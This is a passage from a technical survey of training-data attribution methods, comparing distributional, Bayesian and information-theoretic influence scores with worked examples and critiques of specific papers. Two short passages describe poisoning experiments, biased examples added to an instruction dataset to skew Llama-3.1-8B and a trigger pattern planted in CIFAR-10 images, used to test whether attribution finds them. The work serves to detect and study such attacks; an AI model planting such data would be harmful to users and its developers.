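Knowing which data change the mean therefore barely helps predict which data change the variance. Some of this mismatch is probably noise in the variance estimates. If outputs are normally distributed, a variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20%, which could easily hide the effect of removing a tenth of the data.

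Wasserstein influence captures changes in both the mean and the spread, but it has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones. Its estimate from two independent sets of runs is also positive for an example with no effect, because two finite samples from the same distribution are never identical.

### Predicting the new distribution without retraining

Measuring distributional influence directly would require many training runs for every example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead estimate it from models trained on all the data:

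1. Train several models with different seeds and record the output of each.
2. For each model, estimate how its weights would have differed without the example.
3. Shift each model's weights by its own estimate, and compute the new outputs.
4. Compare the original outputs with the new ones, using whichever measure of difference one has chosen.

Step 2 can use unrolled differentiation or an influence function. In the case of example B, the estimated shifts would be −3, −1, 1 and 3. They average zero, yet they raise the variance because low outputs fall and high outputs rise. If S is the shift in the output, then

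Var(X + S) − Var(X) = 2 Cov(X, S) + Var(S)

To predict a change in variance, a method must therefore capture how the shift differs from run to run, which is harder than getting the average shift right. The size of the shifts also matters, because doubling all of them doubles the first term above and quadruples the second. This can reorder a ranking by variance, although a ranking by mean influence stays the same.

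This is a problem for the influence function EK-FAC, because the changes it predicts are often wrong by a large factor. Mlodozeniec and colleagues correct the scale without retraining. If an approximate inverse Hessian is accurate, multiplying a training gradient by the Hessian and then by that inverse should return the original gradient. They choose the single scaling factor that brings the results closest to the original gradients. The correction improved the benchmark scores only slightly, but without it the predicted distributions looked unreasonable.

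An experiment on the concrete-strength data removed one random 10% of the examples and used unrolled differentiation to predict the resulting outputs of 50 networks. These predictions were closer to the outputs of retrained networks than the original outputs were, in both mean and Wasserstein distance. Unrolled differentiation had also worked for predicting the average effects of removing single examples.

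Changes in variance were harder to predict. On the random subsets, only unrolled differentiation captured them. The influence functions' failure is hard to reconcile with the MNIST result, where influence functions picked images that affect the variance. Perhaps they can find the extreme cases but can't rank random subsets whose effects on the variance are all small.

### Why influence functions can approximate the shift

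Unrolled differentiation can compute a run's shift during training. Let rₜ be the estimated change in the weights at step t if example z had been absent from the start. It begins at zero and follows the rule

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ − ηₜ Hₜ rₜ + ηₜ gₜ

Here ηₜ is the learning rate, Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch's loss, and gₜ is z's share of the batch gradient, which is zero if z is not in the batch. The last term reverses z's contribution to the weight update. The middle term represents the training data pulling the weights back towards the original solution.

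This version needs no record of earlier steps, but it must carry a separate r for every example or group that one might remove. Each r predicts how removing its example or group would change any measured output. MAGIC instead works backwards, and each pass scores all the training examples for a single query.

Late in training, the push and the pull balance on average. The average value of gₜ is (1/n) ∇L(z, θ), so balance requires H r = (1/n) ∇L(z, θ). This is the equation the influence function solves.

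In directions where the loss is flat, however, nothing pulls the weights back, so r keeps whatever it has accumulated. Mlodozeniec and colleagues formalize this in their first theorem, which shows that as training continues, the result of unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function plus a component in the flat directions, and that component can depend on the whole history of the run.

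The theorem doesn't require a unique minimum, as the classical derivation does. Its main assumptions are that

- the loss is smooth and the weights stay bounded
- the learning rate shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that training can still travel any distance
- the run settles at a local minimum, and does so fast enough
- the gradient of z has no component in the flat directions there, since otherwise its pushes would add up without limit.

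Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked the result on a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. Over 103 test inputs, the changes predicted by the two methods correlated at about 0.9 late in training, and agreed better with smaller learning rates. The flat directions had almost no effect on the predicted outputs. This confirms that the two methods approach each other, but does not test whether either predicts the results of retraining.

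The theorem describes the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight in the loss, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the example. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, that both start at 0. One training example has the loss ½(a − 1)² and the other, z, has the loss ½(b − 1)². Training sets both parameters to 1. If z has a tenth of its usual weight, b takes longer to reach 1 but still gets there, so the derivative of the trained parameters with respect to z's weight is zero. The influence function also gives zero, since the gradient of z's loss is zero at b = 1. But if we remove z, b stays at 0. Networks that fit their training data almost perfectly come close to this case.

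### The best small shift between two distributions

The second theorem assumes a Boltzmann distribution over trained models instead of following a training run. The probability density of the weights θ is then proportional to exp(−βJ(θ)), where J is the training loss and β is the inverse temperature. At a low temperature, β is large and almost all the probability lies near the lowest loss. Langevin dynamics, a version of gradient descent with added noise, converges to this distribution in the long run, but ordinary training only resembles Langevin dynamics.

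Reducing the weight of z by ε changes the loss to J(θ) − εL(z, θ), which gives a new Boltzmann distribution. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, at low temperatures and for small enough ε, the influence function brings the models at least as close to this new distribution as any smooth rule that moves each model's weights from θ to θ + ε r(θ). They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

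The reason is visible in the part of the divergence that depends on the rule. At each minimum, it is proportional to

½ rᵀ H r − rᵀ ∇L(z, θ)

This expression is smallest when H r = ∇L(z, θ), the equation that defines the influence function. The theorem assumes bounded derivatives, a lower bound on curvature in non-flat directions, and the same loss on z at every lowest-loss solution.

At low temperatures, the proof divides the divergence by β. As β grows, this removes any contribution from how widely models scatter around each minimum, so the theorem is about where the minima move. It doesn't show that influence functions predict changes in this scatter, which may be part of what variance influence measures.

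### When removal leads training to another solution

Influence functions and unrolled differentiation both approximate the effect of changing the training data as a small shift in each trained model, so they can't predict when the same run would have produced a very different model.

Suppose half of all training runs reach a solution that outputs 0.9 and the other half reach one that outputs 0.1, so the mean output is 0.5. Removing example z raises the share of runs that reach the first solution to 80%, but doesn't change either solution's output. The mean rises to 0.74. However, the method estimates a shift of zero for every model, so it predicts no change in the output distribution, including its mean and variance.

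The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that the loss on z is the same at all the best solutions. Suppose two equally wide minima have the same training loss, but the loss on z is 2 at the first and 1 at the second. Removing z lowers the total loss more at the first minimum, which becomes exp(β/n) times as probable as the second. If β equals n, the first minimum's share rises from 50% to 73%. As the temperature approaches zero, its share after removal approaches 100%.

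Mlodozeniec and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions always give the best local shift, but give the best possible map of any kind only when the change in the data doesn't favour some minima over others. Methods that sample weights from the whole distribution, such as Bayesian ones, can in principle also capture a change in the share of trained models at each minimum.

Distributional attribution can still work when individual runs jump to another solution. It fails only when the share of runs that reach each solution changes. Jordan's experiments suggest that, in long training, almost any tiny change sends a run to a different solution. Predictions for a single seed then fail, but the distribution stays the same as long as equal numbers of runs jump in each direction.

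### Does the distributional view help in practice?

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested it by removing harmful training data. They trained ten vision transformers on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, each with a different seed, and used EK-FAC to choose 5,000 images whose removal should lower the validation loss. They did this both separately for each model, using that model's own scores, and once for all ten models, using the average scores. They then retrained every model with its original seed.

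Both arrangements improved accuracy over training on all the images, and the shared set improved it more on average. If influence functions perfectly predicted what happens under a fixed seed, a set chosen for that seed should have done at least as well. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore conclude that influence functions are more accurate as a distributional method.

The result shows that the fixed-seed predictions were imperfect. But averaging ten sets of scores also reduces their noise, which could improve the choice of images even if the best choice depended on the seed. The test used only mean influence, so it doesn't show whether variance or Wasserstein influence is useful for choosing data.

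Mlodozeniec and colleagues scored training paintings with five image generators and found that the most influential paintings differed depending on whether they used Wasserstein influence, mean influence or one model's scores. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) found that deleting the paintings with the highest attribution scores shifted the distribution of retrained generators more than deleting the same number at random. The retraining runs shared their initial weights, though, so this distribution leaves out one of the main sources of training noise.

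### Influence as the ease of detecting a removal

*f-INE* (Panda et al.) defines the influence of a set of training examples G as how easily an observer can tell from a trained model whether G was removed. Suppose an engineer flips a coin to decide whether to remove G, then trains a model. The observer sees only the model's loss on the query and must decide whether G was missing. The idea comes from differential privacy, which tries to protect the people in a dataset by making such detection hard.

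The observer makes a type I error, or false alarm, by declaring G missing when the model trained on it, and a type II error, or miss, by failing to notice that G was missing. A stricter rule for declaring G missing causes fewer false alarms but more misses. The trade-off curve gives the lowest possible miss rate β for each false-alarm rate α.

If the outputs with and without G are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, and their means differ by δ, the entire curve depends on a single number, μ = δ/σ. In terms of the two error rates,

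μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal distribution.

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the observer declares G missing when the output is more than 1.645σ above its mean over models trained with G. If μ = 1, removing G raises the mean by 1σ, so the threshold is only 0.645σ above the new mean. The output exceeds that threshold, and the observer detects the removal, in about 26% of runs.

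| μ | Removals detected at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 6% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 91% |

An effect a tenth as large as the training noise has a μ of 0.1, so one run reveals almost nothing about it.

Dividing by the noise makes scores comparable between queries. For a single query, however, σ is roughly the same for every removed example, so ranking examples by μ gives much the same order as ranking them by mean influence. The rankings differ only when removing an example changes the shape or spread of the distribution.

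### Why no single ranking is forced

Panda and colleagues give an example with two training examples that both seem harmful. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing the second raises it by one point in 10% of training runs and changes nothing in the rest. The average gain is 0.1 points in both cases.

An engineer who plans to retrain once and wants a dependable gain should remove the first example. One who plans to train 20 models and keep the best should remove the second, which gives an 88% chance that at least one model gains the full point. If accuracy otherwise never varied, the Wasserstein distance would be 0.1 points for the first example and 0.32 for the second, so that measure would also rank the second higher.

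The trade-off curve doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose accuracy also varies between runs for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. These are the chances of detecting each removal:

| False-alarm rate | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 14% |
| 50% | 63% | 55% |

The second example is easier to detect at a low false-alarm rate because its rare gains stand out, while the first is easier to detect at a high rate because its removal affects every run. The two curves cross, so neither example is more influential at every error rate. Influence therefore has no total order, because some pairs of examples can't be ranked until one chooses a purpose.

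Panda and colleagues then argue that training restores an order among examples. A training run consists of many small steps, and each reveals a little about whether G was present. By an argument like the central limit theorem, the combined trade-off curve approaches the normal one as the number of steps grows, so all examples could then be ranked by μ. They also prove that if every step has the same influence μ, k steps together have an influence of at most μ√k. For example, 100 steps with a μ of 0.1 have a combined μ of at most 1.

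The words "at most" leave a gap in the argument, because the combined curve describes an observer who sees the result of every step. A user sees only the final model, which may reveal much less. Even if the observer's curve is normal, the user's curve can have another shape. This happens, for example, when a removal raises accuracy by one point in a tenth of runs, however many steps the training has.

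The limit also requires each step to contribute a vanishing share of the evidence. An example that changes the course of training through one early batch would violate this condition. The theorem therefore doesn't show that ranking examples by μ reflects their effects on the final model.

### Can one training run reveal the distribution?

Measuring μ by its definition would take hundreds of runs with and without each set of examples. The f-INE algorithm replaces these with comparisons inside one run:

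1. Train a model on all the data, including G, and save it at regular checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint, add G to a random batch and compute how closely the batch's average gradient aligns with the query's.
3. Do the same for a random batch without G.
4. Subtract values from a second model, trained on the same data from other initial weights, to remove trends that neighbouring checkpoints share.
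5. Treat the two lists of values as samples from two distributions, compute μ for every possible threshold, and keep the largest in size.

Because of the second model, the algorithm actually uses two training runs, but the same two runs work for all examples and queries. The compute it needs scales the same way as TracIn's.

This procedure never trains a model without G. The two distributions show how gradients vary between batches and checkpoints, which can be very different from the variation between seeds. The √k bound doesn't solve this problem, because it links the influence of one step to an upper limit on the total influence, and the total could be far below that limit.

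Keeping the largest μ also makes the result sensitive to a few extreme values. Suppose there are 100 checkpoints, and the alignment exceeds some threshold at one checkpoint with G and at five without it. The formula gives μ = 2.33 − 1.64 = 0.68. If G had no effect and the checkpoints were independent, the six values above the threshold would still split at least this unevenly about one time in five. Searching through all the thresholds makes a large μ even more likely to occur by chance.

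### Results on digits and on Llama

To test consistency, Panda and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and swapped only the first two images of one class in the data order. Existing methods gave the first of these images a high score when the network saw it early and a much lower score when it came later. The sets of examples that f-INE selected overlapped more across several seeds than those selected by influence functions, TRAK and TracIn. That consistency is desirable if the target is an average over data orders, but it may be an error if the target is one particular run, since the order can change how much an example matters.

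The f-INE paper also gave 20% of the MNIST images wrong labels and measured the share of them that each method found. f-INE found only 0.05% more than TracIn on average, though it beat influence functions by 3.8% and TRAK by 13.9%. f-INE and TracIn both start from gradient products, so comparing whole distributions instead of averages made almost no difference here.

The difference was larger for a language model. Panda and colleagues added 50 biased examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the combined data with three seeds. Negative answers to the test questions increased by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion, compared with a model trained on clean data.

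For Biden, f-INE placed over 60% of the biased examples in the top 20% of its ranking. LESS, which averages gradient similarity over checkpoints, placed 44% there, and a random ranking would place 20%. The f-INE scores also varied less between runs, but Panda and colleagues measured this as the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean, which becomes very large when the mean is near zero. This measure may favour f-INE, which keeps the largest μ it finds and so will rarely give a score near zero.

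One biased example was a short story in which Biden remembers a childhood in Scranton. It scored 2.64 with f-INE, which put it in the top 10%, but 0.04 with LESS. The average alignments with and without the story were almost the same, and f-INE's high score came from a long tail in one distribution. Panda and colleagues present this as a subtle case that an average misses. By their definitions, however, the tail belongs to the batches without the story, so other biased examples in those batches could have produced it.

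If we take 2.64 as the μ of the whole training run, an observer with a 5% false-alarm rate could identify 84% of the runs trained without the story. An effect this large is hard to believe when 49 other biased examples about Biden remain in the data. Five training runs with the story and five without would be enough to check.

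## What does a Bayesian treatment of influence measure?

A Bayesian treatment measures how the average output over a probability distribution of models would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. This change is a covariance, so researchers can estimate it without retraining or inverting a Hessian. In practice, they sample only models close to one trained network. The result is similar to a damped influence function and leaves out the differences between training runs with different seeds.

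### Prior, posterior and temperature

A prior is a probability distribution over a model's weights before it has seen any data. A common choice is a bell curve that makes small weights more likely. The posterior multiplies the prior probability of each setting of the weights by the probability that those weights give to the training data. If the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of its probability, as it is for language models, the posterior density is

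p(θ) ∝ φ(θ) exp(−Σ L(zᵢ, θ))

where φ is the prior. Weights with a low total loss are the most probable, but those with a slightly higher loss keep some probability too.

A tempered posterior changes how much weight the data get. It replaces the sum of the losses with βJ(θ), where J is the average loss over n examples. Setting β = n gives the ordinary posterior, while β = 200 gives the data only as much weight as 200 examples would have. With a flat prior, the tempered posterior is the Boltzmann distribution that Mlodozeniec and colleagues used in their second theorem.

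### Influence as a covariance

As in MAGIC, give each example's loss a weight wᵢ, which is normally 1. The posterior average of the measured output m is

E[m] = ∫ m(θ) φ(θ) exp(−Σ wᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)) dθ / ∫ φ(θ) exp(−Σ wᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)) dθ

Differentiating with respect to the weight of example z brings down a factor of −L(z, θ) in both integrals. The quotient rule then gives

∂E[m]/∂w_z = −E[m L(z)] + E[m] E[L(z)] = −Cov(m, L(z))

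Removing z lowers its weight by 1, so the Bayesian influence function estimates the effect of the removal on m as +Cov(m, L(z)). If m is the loss on a query, a positive covariance means that models that fit z badly also tend to do badly on the query, so training on z helps with the query.

The formula predates its use on neural networks. *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Arbitrary Loss Functions* (2022) traces it to research on how sensitive Bayesian results are to their inputs, and connects it to leave-one-out cross-validation. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) considers a slightly different change, in which the extra weight for one data point comes out of the weight of all the others. The covariance then involves that point's loss minus the average loss.

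The derivation does not require a unique minimum or an invertible Hessian. It also covers the earlier case where removing z raises the share of trained models that output 0.9 instead of 0.1 from 50% to 80%. Methods that shift each trained model slightly fail in that case.

In a posterior, removing z multiplies the probability of each model by exp(L(z, θ)), before rescaling. The models that output 0.9 become four times as probable as the others, so their loss on z must be higher by log 4, or 1.39. The covariance between the loss on z and the output is ¼ × 1.39 × 0.8 = 0.28, close to the true rise of 0.24.

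### A one-parameter example

In the earlier example, the model learns the mean of 1, 2 and 6 from the loss ½(θ − x)². With a flat prior, the posterior is a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1/3. If θ = 3 + u, the loss on the point 6 is 4.5 − 3u + ½u².

If the measured output is θ, its covariance with this loss is −3 × 1/3 = −1, because u and u² are uncorrelated. The classical influence function also predicted a change of −1, and the true change is −1.5.

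The two differ when the output is curved. Let the output be the loss on a query at 0, which is ½θ² = 4.5 + 3u + ½u². The covariance is now

−9 × Var(u) + ¼ Var(u²) = −3 + 0.056 = −2.944

The classical formula gives only the −3. The extra 0.056 estimates how much the average loss rises because the removal leaves less data and so widens the posterior. The true change is −3.29, including +0.083 from this widening.

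The same thing happens with many parameters if the posterior is concentrated around one minimum. It is then roughly normal with covariance (nH)⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of the average loss, and

Cov(m, L(z)) ≈ (1/n) ∇mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) + (1/2n²) trace(H_m H⁻¹ H_z H⁻¹) + …

where H_m and H_z are the Hessians of the output and of the loss on z. The first term is the classical influence function, and it dominates when n is large. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, derive this expansion but note that its assumptions fail for neural networks.

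### Sampling around one trained model

A large network's full posterior is far too big to explore. Kreer and colleagues therefore replace the prior with a penalty for moving away from the trained weights θ̂, which gives the local posterior

p(θ) ∝ exp(−βJ(θ) − (γ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²)

They estimate covariances under it as follows:

1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Record the loss on every training example to be scored and the output for every query.
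3. Take a small step down the gradient of the loss on a random batch, with a pull back towards θ̂, and add random noise to every weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 hundreds of times, and restart from θ̂ several times.
5. Compute the covariance between each example's recorded losses and each query's recorded outputs.

Step 3 is Langevin dynamics with random batches. The procedure works for any differentiable network and at any checkpoint, including those in the middle of training.

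To first order, the local score is an influence function with damping γ/β added to the Hessian of the average loss. In their main retraining experiment, Kreer and colleagues used β = 200 and γ = 10,000, giving a damping of 50. EK-FAC, their main comparison, used a damping of 10⁻⁸. In directions where the loss has curvature much less than 50, the first-order score is effectively a comparison of gradients. β and γ help define the attribution target, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a rigorous way to choose them.

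### Comparison with EK-FAC

Kreer and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 classifier on 47,500 CIFAR-10 images and tested the scores against 100 models retrained on random subsets. They repeated the experiment five times with different seeds. The local Bayesian method and EK-FAC had similar linear datamodeling scores (LDS). The Bayesian method did slightly better when there were few images to score and slightly worse when there were many, though the second difference was within the margin of error. Both methods beat gradient similarity and a single-model version of TRAK.

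The scores varied greatly between the five repetitions, but those of the Bayesian method and EK-FAC rose and fell together. Separate error bars for each method therefore exaggerate the uncertainty about which is better. Comparing the two methods within each repetition would be more informative.

Two details of the test make its results hard to interpret. The model that supplied the scores trained for eight epochs, while the retrained models trained for only one. The paper's formula for the LDS also correlates predictions and outcomes across queries within each subset, rather than across subsets for each query as is usual. If the code follows the formula, the figures aren't comparable with those from other studies.

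On a language model, the Bayesian method did worse than gradient similarity and EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on Wikipedia text and found an LDS of 0.110 for their method, compared with 0.198 for gradient similarity and 0.221 for EK-FAC, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.13. The 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over the sampler's settings. They blame the sampler, which is plausible. A user who can't retrain models couldn't run the same search, because measuring LDS requires retraining.

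Which method is faster depends on the task. EK-FAC first has to fit its approximation of the Hessian, and can then score many queries with little extra computation. The Bayesian method needs no fitting, but it must run every scored example and every query through the model at each draw. EK-FAC was about five times faster for the small image classifier. For the largest Pythia models, with 400 training passages and 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster. The Pythia comparison measured only speed, because retraining such models many times would have taken too much computation.

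The Bayesian method can also score every pair of tokens (words or parts of words) in one pass. In Pythia-2.8B, it linked "She" to its French translation "elle" and "3" to "three". But when Kreer and colleagues ranked whole passages by their influence on an answer about the model's objectives, neither method's top passages were easy to interpret.

### Why influence can change sign during training

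The covariance can change abruptly if the posterior is split between two kinds of solution. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, call these phases. If a share π of the probability is in phase 1 and the rest is in phase 2, then

Cov(m, L) = π Cov₁ + (1 − π) Cov₂ + π(1 − π)(m₁ − m₂)(L₁ − L₂)

Here Cov₁ and Cov₂ are the covariances within each phase, m₁ and m₂ are the phases' average outputs, and L₁ and L₂ are their average losses. The last term is largest when the phases are equally probable, so influence may peak during a transition.

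Suppose the covariance between an example's loss and a query's loss is 0.02 within each phase. Moving from phase 1 to phase 2 lowers the average loss on the example by 0.6 and raises the loss on the query by 0.5. Halfway through the transition, the covariance is 0.02 − ¼ × 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.055. The example appears helpful before the transition, harmful during it and helpful again afterwards.

Lee and colleagues tested the idea on a small linear network that learned 15 features of eight plants and animals. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. The dog example initially helped the network learn about the sparrow, because both are animals, but hindered it later, when the network was learning how mammals differ from birds. The influence between mammals and birds was greatest when the network began to separate them.

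Retraining without the dog example gave a similar pattern of changes in loss over time. This match is less impressive because Lee and colleagues had chosen the sampler's settings to agree with retraining. They also tried removing the dog for only 100 of the 10,000 epochs, starting at different times. Removing it at around epoch 3,000 harmed learning about the cat the most, and removing it at around epoch 6,000 helped the most, in line with the influence scores.

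The damped classical influence function showed the same sign changes. It uses the gradients and Hessian at a single point, so in this network the sign changes don't depend on a posterior split between phases. A simpler explanation is that two examples can match in what the network is learning at one stage and conflict in what it learns next.

### Timing in language models

Lee and colleagues also tracked influence in small Pythia models. At the start of training, opening and closing brackets briefly helped the model predict each other, then began to interfere. Influence between tokens that continue a repeated pattern grew until about step 30,000 and then declined, roughly matching the known development of induction heads. In a second model with more frequent checkpoints, this influence rose sharply as the heads formed. The direct measure of the heads' activity began to rise slightly earlier,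 so the rise in influence was not an early sign of their formation.

To test whether timing matters, Lee and colleagues trained a three-million-parameter model several times with the same initial weights and data order. In each run, they quadrupled the weight of repeated-pattern tokens for a different window of 500 steps. Doing this very early delayed the induction heads or prevented them from forming properly, but at step 4,000 or 5,000 it made them form as early as step 5,000, instead of around step 7,000.

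Each window has only one run, so repeating the experiment with other seeds would show how much of the difference is due to timing.

If an example's influence changes sign during training, methods that add up its effects over the whole run may give a total near zero. Lee and colleagues point out that this total can be correct and still obscure the example's effect at a particular stage.

### Information about a query

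Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, measure how much a set of training examples reduces uncertainty about a query. Their information loss is the rise in the entropy of the prediction when the set S is missing. If the prediction is normally distributed, this is

½ log (variance without S / variance with all the data)

Information gain instead compares training on S alone with having no data at all:

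½ log (variance with no data / variance with S alone)

Suppose we want to know a number with a prior variance of 1, and two training examples each report it with a noise variance of 0.01. These are the scores in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms:

| Set | Information loss | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Either example | 0.34 | 2.31 |
| Both examples | 2.65 | 2.65 |

Losing one example matters little because the other provides the same information. The second example adds only 0.34 to the information gain from the first. A selection method that accounts for this will select an example with new information instead of another near-copy.

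A trained network gives one prediction with no variance, so Tailor and colleagues approximate it by a Gaussian process, a model in which the outputs for all inputs are jointly normal. The covariance between two outputs is the inner product of their gradients with respect to the weights. To choose a set by information gain, the algorithm repeatedly adds the example that most reduces the remaining variance at the query.

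In this approximation, the variance doesn't depend on the training labels, so a wrongly labelled photograph gets the same score as a correctly labelled one, and the scores don't distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones. The discount for overlap depends on the assumed noise. Tailor and colleagues prove that both measures approach the same formula as the noise grows, which is a plain sum over the examples with no discount.

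They also say that information gain has diminishing returns, which would guarantee that the greedy search finds a set with at least 63% of the best possible gain, but information gain about a single query does not always have diminishing returns. Suppose the query depends on a, one example gives a + b, and another gives b, where a and b are independent. The second example alone provides no information about a, but it helps us determine a once we have the first.

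The experiments don't depend on that guarantee. Tailor and colleagues removed the top-ranked examples with the same label as the query, retrained, and counted new errors. Removing the examples chosen by their methods caused the most errors on pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10, where TRAK came close. For the language model BERT, EK-FAC tended to do best when they removed few examples.

In another test, they added a small pattern to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed those images' labels. For test images with the pattern, information loss put all 50 relevant training images in its top 50. EK-FAC found 6% of them. Similarity between the network's internal representations found 98.5%, so this task doesn't need a measure of uncertainty.

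The evidence for discounting overlap was clearer when the methods were used to choose small training sets. A network retrained on 500 CIFAR-10 images chosen by information gain reached 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for random images and 23.2% for images chosen by EK-FAC. Much of EK-FAC's disadvantage came from choosing too many images of some classes, but information gain still did better after Tailor and colleagues balanced the classes.

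### Covariance across fine-tuned models

*DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes many copies of a trained model, each on a random subset of the data and with random changes to the training objective. The score is the covariance between the losses on a training example and a query across the copies, though the experiments use the correlation instead.

The random changes push each copy along a random mixture of the training gradients. The covariance of the resulting weights is proportional to H⁻¹FH⁻¹/n, where F is the average product of each gradient with its own transpose. If F is close to the Hessian H, this covariance is proportional to H⁻¹/n, and the covariance of the losses approximates the influence function.

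On CIFAR-10, DAUNCE had an LDS similar to or higher than EK-FAC's. Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems. Removing the examples DAUNCE ranked highest reduced accuracy more than removing those LoGRA selected. One version of DAUNCE requires only fine-tuning access and the model's losses, so they could apply it to OpenAI's proprietary GPT models.

### Does training sample from the posterior?

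The covariance formula is exact for a posterior because removing z multiplies the probability of each model by exp(L(z, θ)). Removing z from a training set may not change the distribution of trained models in this way. For example, if some seeds lead to poorly trained models with high losses on everything, the loss on any training example will correlate across runs with the loss on any query. The formula would then give a nonzero influence even for an example whose removal would change nothing.

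Ordinary training resembles posterior sampling when steps are small, batches are much smaller than the dataset, and gradient noise varies slowly with the weights (*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, 2026). Under these conditions, the temperature depends on the learning rate, batch size and dataset size. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue that late in training, the weights settle into a tempered posterior adjusted for which nearby regions training can reach. Their result is about the local distribution, so it supports sampling around a checkpoint more than using the full posterior.

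*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) argues that training real networks probably does not sample from the full posterior. Even Langevin dynamics, which is designed to do so, would need an unrealistically long time to move between distant solutions. For example, if 90% of initial weights lead downhill to a solution with only 10% of the posterior probability, about 90% of ordinary training runs will end there, rather than the 10% expected from posterior sampling.

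Making the noise very small doesn't remove the difference. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that the result depends on the order of two limits. If noisy training runs for an unlimited time and the noise then shrinks to zero, the models concentrate on the most probable solutions. But training without noise from the start can stay forever at the first solution it reaches. Lee and colleagues say the main theoretical gap in their work is the link between Bayesian learning and ordinary training.

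The local posterior avoids some of these problems because its samples stay close to one trained network, which excludes the other solutions that different seeds would reach. In the earlier example of models that output 0.9 or 0.1, a local sampler started at either solution would miss the change in the share of models that reach each one, and would estimate an effect of about zero. Averaging local scores over several trained models reduces the dependence on one seed but still misses this change. Nguyen and colleagues also called their study of training noise Bayesian, but they measured variation between actual training runs.

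The spread of a posterior matches the variation between models trained on fresh datasets only when the model's assumptions about the data are correct and the prior is weak, according to *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (2023).

| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Full Bayesian influence | How would the posterior average change if this example had a slightly different weight? |
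| Local Bayesian influence | How would the average over models near this checkpoint change? |
| Stagewise influence | How does that local effect differ between stages of training? |
| Information loss | How much less certain would the approximate model be about the query without this set? |
| Information gain | How much would this set alone reveal about the query? |
| DAUNCE | How do the losses on this example and the query vary together when the model is slightly perturbed? |

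## Do the effects of single examples add up when a group is removed?

The effects of single examples rarely add up exactly, even when the model is just an average. In logistic regression, the sum of influence scores ranks groups well by how much their removal changes the model, though it tends to understate the size of the change. In neural networks, the sum can rank groups of similar examples almost at random, and adding a correction for pairs of examples helps. The effect of removing a random group is much easier to predict than the effect of removing a group of similar examples.

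### Two 10s and eight 0s

Suppose a model learns the mean of ten numbers, two 10s and eight 0s. The mean is 2. Removing either 10 lowers it to about 1.111, a drop of about 0.889. Removing both leaves only zeros, so the mean falls by 2, which is more than the sum of the two separate effects, about 1.778.

Additivity would require the group effect to equal the sum of the separate effects. The interaction is the difference between them. For two examples a and b,

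interaction = Δ({a, b}) − Δ(a) − Δ(b)

Here it is −2 + 1.778 = −0.222. The second 10 matters more once the first is removed, because it is then one of nine numbers instead of ten.

Now suppose the measured output is the square of the mean. Removing one of the 10s lowers it from 4 to 1.235, and removing both lowers it to 0. The separate effects add up to −5.53, but the group effect is only −4, so the interaction is +1.53. The data and the model are the same as before, but the interaction has the opposite sign, so whether two examples reinforce each other or overlap can depend on which output is measured.

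The influence function estimates that removing one 10 changes the mean by (2 − 10)/10 = −0.8. Its estimate for a group is always the sum of its estimates for the members, so its estimate for removing both 10s is −1.6. This falls short of the actual change of −2 because the influence function underestimates each separate effect and leaves out the interaction.

Interactions have two sources. The weights may change in a way that isn't proportional to the number of examples removed, as with the mean. The output may also be a curved function of the weights, as with the squared mean.

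### How well does the sum rank groups?

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested the sum on groups designed to make it fail. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets, ranging from 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish to 55,000 handwritten digits. For each dataset, they built up to 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25 to 25% of the training data. Some groups shared a class, a cluster or similar values of one feature. Others consisted of examples that all had strongly positive or all had strongly negative influence on the same test example. They then retrained the model without each group in turn.

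The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 to 0.99, whether the effect was on the prediction for a test example, the loss on that example, or the loss on the removed examples. However, the predicted sizes were often far off. The sum of the single-example effects usually had the right sign but was too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

Some of this agreement may come from the range of group sizes. The largest groups were 100 times the size of the smallest, and larger groups tend to have larger effects, so a method could get much of the ranking right without estimating the effect per example very well.

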